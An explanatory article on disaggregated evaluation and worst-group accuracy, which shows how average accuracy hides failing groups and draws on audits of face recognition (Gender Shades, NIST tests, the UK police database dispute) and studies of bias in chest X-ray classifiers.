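# Disaggregated evaluation and worst-group accuracy for high-stakes classifiers

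## How can a good average hide a failing group?

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring a classifier's performance separately for each of several groups of cases. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the measured groups. Developers and auditors use both mainly where a wrong answer can do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis, policing or detecting obstacles in front of a train.

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. Many high-stakes classifiers give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an X-ray shows a disease. Usually the program computes a score and answers yes when the score passes a threshold that its developers chose. The developers run it on a test set, which contains cases with known answers that were not used in training, and count the results in a confusion matrix. This four-cell table shows how many positives the classifier caught, how many positives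 it missed, how many negatives it wrongly flagged, and how many negatives it correctly passed over. Aggregate accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier got right. The false negative rate is the share of real positives that it missed, and the false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it flagged. Medical researchers mostly report the complements, sensitivity (the share of real positives caught) and specificity (the share of real negatives passed over).

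A classifier can have high overall accuracy but low sensitivity, which is the share of actual cases it detects. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. Its overall accuracy was 87%, but its sensitivity was 47%, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. Both figures are possible because the condition is uncommon. They imply that roughly 15% of the images show it, so a program that always answered no would have been about 85% accurate.

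Accuracy was nearly the same for men (88%) and women (87%). But when Bissoto and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups of similar cases, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%. In the least accurate group, the classifier labeled nearly every image positive. In another group, whose images tended to show support devices such as tubes, accuracy was 91% but sensitivity was only 15%. A ranking by accuracy alone would have placed that group among the best served, so a breakdown usually needs to include error rates as well.

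*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes the standard procedure as splitting the test data by group and computing the metrics separately for each. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, lists it as the most common measure of how well a classifier withstands spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold for most training examples and fail for the rest.

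Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed how far accuracy in the worst group can fall below the average. They trained neural networks in the standard way to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender was 41.1%. On Waterbirds, a dataset they built by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. On the training images, the same networks were right at least 99.9% of the time even in the worst group, so accuracy for each group has to be measured on cases that the network has not seen.

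### The average as a weighted sum

The explanation is arithmetic. Take a test set of $n$ cases and divide it into groups that do not overlap. Group $g$ has $n_g$ cases, and the classifier gets $m_g$ of them wrong. The aggregate error $E$ is then

$$E = \sum_g \frac{m_g}{n} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\cdot\frac{m_g}{n_g} = \sum_g p_g\, e_g$$

where $p_g$ is the group's share of the test set and $e_g$ is the error rate inside the group. Each group's error enters the total only in proportion to its share.

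Suppose a group makes up 2% of cases, and a classifier gets 40% of them wrong but only 1% of all other cases. In a test set of 10,000 cases, it makes 80 errors on the group's 200 cases and 98 errors on the other 9,800. Its overall accuracy is 98.2%, even though the group accounts for 45% of the 178 errors.

Someone who watches only the average has little reason to fix this. Cutting the small group's error from 40% to 1% would raise aggregate accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, but cutting everyone else's error from 1% to 0.2% would do the same without helping the failing group.

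The same identity gives a limit on how badly a group can do. No term in the sum is negative, so $p_g e_g$ cannot exceed $E$, and therefore

$$e_g \le \frac{E}{p_g}$$

with equality when every error in the test set falls on that one group. At 98% aggregate accuracy, a group with half of the cases can have an error of at most 4%. For a group with a tenth of the cases the limit is 20%. For a group with 2% it reaches 100%: the classifier can be wrong about every member and right about everybody else. So a high average does protect large groups. It guarantees nothing at all to a group whose share is no larger than the aggregate error.

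In CelebA, the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or a little under 1%. The aggregate error on the test images was 5.2%, which is possible even if the classifier gets every image in a group of that size wrong. If blond men are the group with 41.1% accuracy, their errors account for only about half a percentage point of the 5.2%.

### When the mix of cases changes

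The average weights each group by its share of the test set, which may differ from its share in use. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, note that researchers commonly collect a large dataset and split it at random to get a test set. Such a test set has whatever mix of groups the researchers collected. A hospital with older patients or a railway line with more fog will have a different mix. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) both use the term "subpopulation shift" for cases where the groups stay the same but their proportions change.

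*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Neither made a mistake, and their results differ only because they tested different proportions of cats and dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers could have reached this figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs by the real ratio, but that requires the separate results, which can't be recovered from the 94% alone.

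The effect grows with the gap between groups. If the 2% group, which has a 40% error rate, made up 30% of cases at a new site, the aggregate accuracy there would be 87.3% instead of 98.2%.

Worst-group accuracy does not depend on each group's share of the data. Aggregate accuracy is the average of the group accuracies weighted by those shares, so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy for any mix of the measured groups. Jo and colleagues describe worst-group accuracy as the accuracy under the most extreme mix, in which every case comes from the worst group. This lower bound holds only if the cases within each group stay of the same kind, and they point out that this condition can easily fail for small groups, whose few examples may represent the group poorly.

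Medical researchers met the same problem long before machine learning researchers did. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces it to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein on studies that included too narrow a range of patients. A test is most likely to err on people close to the cut-off between healthy and ill, and the share of such people varies between settings. A pregnancy test, for instance, would look better in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or clearly not, than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore also averages over a mix of patients.

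The difference can affect treatment. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor who is considering a test for a bacterial infection that affects one in ten of his patients with respiratory symptoms. A study that compared hospital patients who had the infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic found that the test's sensitivity and specificity were both 97%, which would give a patient who tests positive a 78% chance of having the infection. A study in the general population found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which would lower that chance to 50%.

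### Groups that only a combination reveals

Breaking results down by one property at a time can hide a failing group for the same reason the average can. In the invented results below, a classifier reads scans of men and women taken on two scanners.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B | Both scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 180 of 3,000 wrong (6%) | 20 of 1,000 wrong (2%) | 200 of 4,000 wrong (5%) |
| Women | 20 of 1,000 wrong (2%) | 35 of 100 wrong (35%) | 55 of 1,100 wrong (5%) |
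| Everyone | 200 of 4,000 wrong (5%) | 55 of 1,100 wrong (5%) | 255 of 5,100 wrong (5%) |

The classifier's error is 5% for both men and women, and 5% on each scanner. Yet it is wrong about more than a third of the women on scanner B. They make up one eleventh of the women, so by the limit derived above, their error could be as high as 55% while the error for all women stayed at 5%. Women on scanner B are an intersectional group, meaning a group defined by two or more properties together.

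Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a starker example. A population is split evenly by race and, independently, by gender, and a classifier gives a positive result only to black men and white women. Half of each race and half of each gender get a positive result, but no black women do. They found similar but less extreme patterns when they applied ordinary learning methods to real data.

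An American court once considered race and sex separately in this way. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) retells the case from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. Emma DeGraffenreid took part in a 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges rejected the claim, noting that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white and the factory workers were all men, so neither group included Black women.

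Not every subset of cases can count as a group. Kearns and colleagues observe that every imperfect classifier fails completely on one subset, the cases it got wrong. A breakdown is informative only if the members of a group share a property other than having been misclassified.

### When an average is the wrong goal

Burnell and colleagues grant that averages show performance at a glance and make systems easy to compare. Averages become a problem when people treat them as a statement of the classifier's purpose.

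The AI alignment essay *low stakes alignment* describes when a good average is enough. It defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only about average behaviour over a long time. The damage a system can do before its developers collect new data and retrain it must be small compared with everything at stake. Developers can then tolerate errors and correct them as they appear. A missed tumour or an undetected person on the track does not meet these conditions, because the harm is done before anyone can retrain the system, and correct answers about other people do not make up for it.

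Averaging also treats errors as interchangeable when they are not. In a surveillance example from Mitchell and colleagues, the people who run a system may care most about a low false negative rate, while the people being watched care about a low false positive rate. Accuracy counts both errors the same. Burnell and colleagues mention an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital deciding whether to replace its radiologists with the system or use it alongside them needs to know about those cases, and the overall score doesn't show them.

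In the example with 98.2% accuracy, a member of the small group faces 40 times the risk of error that everyone else does. If the cause is a lasting property such as skin type or an implanted device, that person faces the higher risk at every test, so it does not even out over their life.

### Kinds of group, and where the practice comes from

The groups need not be demographic. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaking results down by people, instrument and environment, since a face detector may do worse with a certain lens, in low light or in humid air. Groups can also be places, such as hospitals or regions, or kinds of content. In one dataset that Sagawa and colleagues used, for example, pairs of sentences are grouped by whether they contain words like "never". Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, recommend such breakdowns in medical imaging both to find out whether a model serves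 some patients worse than others and to expose technical failures, such as those on a specific recording device, that an overall result would hide.

Reporting results by group is older than the term "disaggregated evaluation". In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring sponsors of clinical trials to break down their results by groups such as age, race and gender. Mitchell and colleagues brought a similar demand to machine learning in a paper that already listed the term among its keywords. They proposed that developers publish a model card with every trained model, a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, the data behind it and its performance. They said the card should report results for single properties and for combinations of them, with confidence intervals (ranges that show the uncertainty from a limited sample) where possible.

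The two sample cards from Mitchell and colleagues show how a classifier's errors can differ between groups. When a smile detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so a larger share of their real smiles went undetected. The other card covers two versions of a commercial classifier for toxic comments. The early version performed poorly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one performed more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they recommend outside audits as well.

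When Mitchell and colleagues wrote, systematic errors tended to surface only after a product was in use and the people it failed had complained. One of those people was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face and went on to measure how such systems perform on others. Disaggregated evaluation has since become so common that Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) call it ubiquitous in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, though they warn that a gap between groups still needs interpretation.

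## What have audits of face analysis found?

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. Overall accuracy ranged from about 88% to 94%, but the programs misclassified between 21% and 35% of the darker-skinned women, compared with fewer than 1% of the lighter-skinned men.

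### Gender Shades and its sequel

Existing collections of faces contained too few darker-skinned women to measure this well. IJB-A, a US government benchmark, included about 22 among its 500 people (4.4%). Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They picked countries with many women in parliament and where most people's skin colour is near the light or dark end of the range. A dermatologist settled each person's type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin colours.

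In April and May 2017, the programs misclassified the following shares of each group. The head counts follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
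| All women | 567 | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All men | 703 | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| All darker-skinned | 589 | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| All lighter-skinned | 681 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The figures of 20.8% to 34.7% seem to be the shares of darker-skinned women whom the programs took for men. The paper defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of "female" guesses that were wrong, but Buolamwini and Gebru appear to have swapped the labels for positive predictive value and true positive rate. IBM's results show this. If its program misclassified 34.7% of the 271 darker-skinned women and 12.0% of the 318 darker-skinned men, it called 177 of the women and 38 of the men female. Then 177 of its 215 "female" guesses were right, or 82.3%, the figure the paper lists as the true positive rate.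 The paper probably also contains a misprint, because the totals for Face++ imply an error of 9% to 10% for lighter-skinned women, not 6.0%.

Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, but a breakdown by skin type alone would have made darker skin look like the problem.

Image quality could have explained the gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform in pose than the African ones. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose parliament has both lighter- and darker-skinned members and publishes consistently good photographs. The error for darker-skinned women there was 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, much the same as in the full set. Microsoft's program made no errors on the other South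 Africans. Only about 27 of them were lighter-skinned women, so a perfect score on that group is weak evidence. But there were about 154 darker-skinned women, and their results make it unlikely that bad photographs from other countries caused the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru don't attribute the gap to skin colour alone, and suggest that skin colour may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data.

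In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reported an August 2018 retest on the same portraits. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The program with the 30.4-point fall must have started near 35%, which leaves an error of just over 4%. Reducing the worst group's error also reduced overall error, because that group had produced most of the errors.

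Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's program had an error rate of 8.7% overall and 31.4% for darker-skinned women, and Kairos's had rates of 6.6% and 22.5%. In both cases, darker-skinned women accounted for roughly three-quarters of the errors. The contrast with the named companies suggests, but doesn't prove, that publicity pushed those companies to act. The first audit had no results for Amazon or Kairos, so they may have been improving too. Buolamwini and Gebru had also offered their test portraits for download, so some of the named companies' gains may be specific to those faces.

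### Matching faces is a different task

A gender classifier assigns a photograph one of two labels that its developers chose in advance. A face recognition program, which has no built-in list of people, compares two photographs. It converts each one into a set of numbers and computes a similarity score from the two sets. If the score reaches a threshold, the program reports a match, meaning that both photographs show the same person. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

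Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that people had widely cited studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, even though those studies had not tested it. Their study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US government databases of mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

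False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In one-to-one comparisons of good application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times as common among women as among men. Several programs developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces in the training data affect these rates, although Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes.

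False negatives depended more on the photograph. Black people had the lowest false negative rates in mugshots, which police take with standardised equipment. In border photographs, which were of lower quality, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than other people.

Most systems apply a single threshold to everyone, so Grother and colleagues insist on reporting false positive and false negative rates for each group at that threshold. Many academic studies had instead compared groups' false negative rates at the same false positive rate, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. This hides the differences in false positives that occur in practice.

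The difference matters most when a program searches a whole database for a face. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people with probability $f$, and the database holds $N$ photographs. In a simple model, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If a face recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a search of 30,000 photographs of other people has about a 3% chance of returning at least one false match. For a group with ten times that error rate, the chance is about 26%. These figures assume that a search is a series of independent one-to-one comparisons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that tracks differences in error rates between groups, cautions that some programs search in other ways, so their searches need separate tests.

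Programs differ widely in such tests. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, describes one program whose false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. With another program, the rate was 19 times higher for West African women. With a third, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women.

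Part of such a gap can come from the database. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) explains that a group's false positives depend on the program, on how many of the group's members are in the database, and on how often somebody searches for them. NIST's test database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had over three times as many chances of a false positive within her own group as a search for an Eastern European woman, which accounts for a small part of a 200-fold gap. The database held only 10,675 West African women, which should have lowered their false positive rate rather than raised it.

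### The 2026 results by group and by camera

NIST now continually publishes results for one-to-one matching. To compare groups, it sets each program's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a false match. It uses only good frontal portraits, and the two people in each pair are of the same sex, age group and region of birth. One summary of the results is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every group has the same false match rate and approaches 1 as the false matches concentrate in a few groups.

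*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports that the median Gini coefficient in September 2026 was 0.62 and the lowest was 0.25. West Africans had the worst results of any regional group with 97.3% of programs, women had worse results than men with 98.8%, and people aged 65 and over had the worst results of any age group with 98.2%.

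Good photographs don't remove this gap. NIST attributes most false positives to real similarity between faces, which a program may be worse at telling apart if its training data included few people from their group. False negatives are much more sensitive to how the photograph is taken. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin. A camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle, so bad placement can create a gap between groups.

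The difference between cameras is large even for the best programs. Biometric Update, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, compared the leading results from NIST's October and November 2026 updates. With thresholds that allow one false match in a million comparisons, the lowest miss rates were:

| Photographs compared | Lowest miss rate |
|---|---|
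| Visa photograph and border photograph | 0.14% |
| Two border photographs | 0.28% |
| Self-service kiosk photograph and border photograph | 3.72% |

Travellers at a kiosk may not face the camera, and the lighting varies. A miss was about 27 times more likely there than in the easiest of these comparisons. In the September results, miss rates at kiosks were already near 4% for every program except one from the newcomer Sparktex International, which had a rate of 0.53%.

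### The UK police database

British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera, and the program returns the most similar faces. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, in its *Summary* (2025) of an accuracy test it commissioned.

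The National Physical Laboratory (2025) reported the test in full in *Facial Recognition Technologies*. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, examined the program that the police use, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. It used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets to search about 180,000 reference images. Almost all the reference images were custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The database contained another picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

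With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so the program did almost equally well for every group. But without a threshold, a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a list of faces, all of them wrong. A threshold is meant to prevent this, and once the laboratory applied one, the program no longer did about equally well for every group.

| Group | False positives at 0.7 | False positives at 0.8 | False positives at 0.9 | True matches found at 0.8 | True matches found at 0.9 |
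|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Almost all the false positives for Black people came from searches for women. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive in the test, but the program then missed 17% of the true matches for Black men, compared with 1% for Asian men. So the worst-served group was Black women at 0.8 and Black men at 0.9. An auditor could not have predicted this change from the false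 positive rates at 0.8, where Black men had one of the lower rates.

A false positive directly affects a stranger in the database, not the person in the submitted picture. The stranger may become a suspect and usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person pictured. The laboratory estimated who these strangers would be at a threshold of 0.7. Black women would be 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates if police searched equally often for each group, and 9% if searches followed the pattern of arrests. The laboratory concludes that the choice of people to search for can matter more than the program's bias. That is true of this comparison, but the arrest-based estimate still shows the bias. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests the laboratory used but would be 9% of the wrong candidates, while white men account for 69% of the arrests but would be only 29% of the wrong candidates.

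### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs had known of the problem for over a year when the Home Office published these results in December 2025. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, found documents showing that the chiefs learned in September 2024 that an earlier review by the laboratory had found more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the order after forces complained about getting fewer leads. Biometric Update, in *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, dates both the announcement to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024.

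According to the documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias, and the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. That drop is much steeper than the one in the laboratory's test, where raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced true matches by about seven percentage points. Some of the lost results must have been false positives. Others were probably true matches from blurred or badly lit pictures, which tend to score lower than the laboratory's good photographs. The police's case depends on how many of each were lost, which can't be worked out from the two percentages.

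The council's lead for the database defended the reversal in a statement quoted by the news site DESIblitz. The lead said the council had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The lead added that the council had reissued its training and guidance, and was confident that these safeguards protected the public from the bias.

The Home Office gives a similar account, acknowledging that the program is more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances" and stressing that a trained user and an investigating officer must both check every possible match. It reports that at the setting police use, the program finds a true match in over 99% of searches. Wilding and Boffey could not get the Home Office or the council to disclose that setting. But in the laboratory's published results, true matches reached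 99% only at thresholds of 0.8 and below, where the differences in false positives are large.

The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only shortly before publication. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

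The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use facial recognition, and it reported in November 2026. In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS credited the police with taking steps on bias but found that they needed to do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests. The human checks were less reliable than officials had implied. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and needs corroboration, according to extracts LBC published in *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. Twelve of the 43 forces in England and Wales had audited at least the required number of search records, but 22 had submitted an incomplete audit return or none.

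The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Record-keeping was poor, so their failure to establish a link is little evidence that there was none. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that police were still using the same algorithm at biased settings.

### Have the best systems closed the gap?

Defenders of face recognition can point to progress. Even in 2019, Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positives between groups for some of the search programs they tested, including one from the French company Idemia. The best programs now miss so few true matches on good photographs that any difference between groups in missed matches can affect only a few people. Idemia also makes the program that will replace Cognitec's in the UK. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) has tested the new program, and the Home Office reports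 that police can use it at settings with no significant variation between groups.

However, a test can find "no significant variation" even when error rates differ between groups. In the Cognitec test at a threshold of 0.85, 1.2% of searches for Black women produced a false positive, compared with none for white people, but the laboratory judged the differences at that threshold not statistically significant. A test with a few hundred volunteers can be too small to detect gaps that would matter over 300,000 searches a year.

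Higher accuracy does not by itself spread false matches more evenly across groups. Two of the programs that led NIST's border comparisons in September 2026, from ROC and SenseTime, had Gini coefficients of 0.68 and 0.73, both worse than the median. NIST sets every program's threshold to give the same overall false match rate, so a more accurate program has fewer misses, but its false matches can remain just as concentrated in a few groups.

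The tests also leave out the hardest pictures. Grother and colleagues used no images from surveillance video, although police often start from security footage. The laboratory's volunteers posed for photographs that were generally sharp.

Organisations do not always run the best systems or use them with care. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved a mistaken face match. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. Nine cases are too few to measure a gap between groups, and officers contributed to the errors by ignoring other evidence. The case of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is more relevant to such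 a gap. US regulators barred it from using face recognition in its stores for five years, noting that false positives were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

The evidence supports a narrower version of the defenders' claim. Some programs have small gaps under good conditions, and a buyer who tests them can choose one. But most programs in NIST's 2026 results still produce false matches at very uneven rates across groups, and the UK police were still using a program two years after their chiefs learned of its gap.

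## Do averages also hide failures in hospitals, terrain and sensor conditions?

Classifiers for medical scans, satellite images and radar can also perform well on average but badly on a particular group. In medicine the group is sometimes demographic, as in the audits of face analysis, but some of the largest gaps are between scanners, scan settings or hospitals. Performance may be worse for a group because it has few training examples, because it gives the instrument a weaker signal, or because the classifier learned a shortcut that fails for that group.

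### Chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on three large American collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. One of the labels, "no finding", meant that the X-ray showed none of the listed diseases. A patient counted as underdiagnosed if the network gave this label to an X-ray that did show disease. If a hospital used such a network to decide whom a doctor sees first, an underdiagnosed patient would wait longer.

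The networks did well by the usual summary measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a random image with a disease gets a higher score than a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it does not depend on any threshold. Averaged over all labels, it ranged from 0.805 to 0.859, depending on the collection.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues turned scores into diagnoses by applying one threshold to everyone. In the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Belonging to two of these groups often raised the rate further. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. But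 the smallest intersectional groups did not consistently have the highest rates.

The pattern did not hold in one collection, from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health, where men and people over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. Small numbers may be part of the reason, since the test set held only 37 "no finding" images of people over 80. The centre also admits only patients with illnesses that its doctors are studying, so its patients differ from those of an ordinary hospital.

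Newer models also show gaps between groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and doctors' reports on them, without disease labels. On 666 X-rays from Stanford, it roughly matched or outperformed three radiologists at detecting several conditions, with an AUROC of 0.938 for fluid around the lungs. But its miss rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. The comparison by race is weak, however. If the 666 images have the same makeup as the full Stanford collection, only about 36 show Black patients, and even fewer show Black patients with any given disease.

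A larger test on Spanish X-rays covered 48 findings that CheXzero could detect reasonably well. The model's miss rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points on 31 of these findings. Its miss rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by more than 20 points on 45 of them.

Yang and colleagues suspect that CheXzero uses demographic information as a shortcut when diagnosing disease. From the model's internal representation of an X-ray, a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.92 and whether the patient was Black with an AUROC of 0.78. Radiologists guessed race barely better than chance. This makes the shortcut possible, but a model can encode a person's race without using it to diagnose disease.

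### One threshold, different error rates

Error rates can differ between groups even when a model tells sick from healthy equally well in each. Suppose a model scores every patient in one group ten points higher than similar patients in other groups. The ranking of patients within that group stays the same, so the group's AUROC is unchanged. But more of its patients, both sick and healthy, score above the shared threshold, so the group gets more false alarms and fewer missed diagnoses.

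Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested how common this pattern is in 133 models, 117 of them for chest X-rays, using more than 700,000 images from ten public collections. Each model had one threshold, set to catch 80% of positive cases in the validation data. Only two hospitals, in Boston and Stanford, had recorded patients' race. None of the 117 chest X-ray models showed a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups at either hospital, but false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In the median model, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays in Boston and 6 at Stanford.

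Sutariya and Petersen had found something similar with one model and 1,757 Boston X-rays. They reproduced the gap between racial groups reported in 2021 when they used a shared threshold, but found no significant difference in AUROC. In the original study, groups with more underdiagnosis also tended to have fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks were selectively labelling underserved patients as healthy, since random errors would have raised both rates. A shift in scores would produce the same pattern, and a hospital could correct it by changing a threshold instead of retraining the model.

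In Boston, the AUROC gap between the best and worst racial groups typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, so the test could have missed smaller differences. False alarms differed by race, but no model showed a significant racial difference in sensitivity within either hospital. The 2026 results therefore do not establish that the newer models miss more disease in one racial group than in another.

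Lotfinia and colleagues also show how a gap between hospitals can look like a gap between racial groups. The median gap in false positive rates was 21 per 100 when all patients were pooled, well above the figure for either hospital alone. Every Hispanic patient in the test came from Boston, and about three-quarters of the Asian patients came from Stanford. Similarly, half of the models ranked patients less well for some types of insurance than for others, but no significant difference remained among patients of similar age. Of the X-rays of patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, 81% were of older people.

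Scarce data does not seem to explain the racial gap in false alarms. Lotfinia and colleagues trained some of their image encoders, the parts of a model that turn images into numbers, on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category. The gap persisted, but the final classifiers still learned from unbalanced data.

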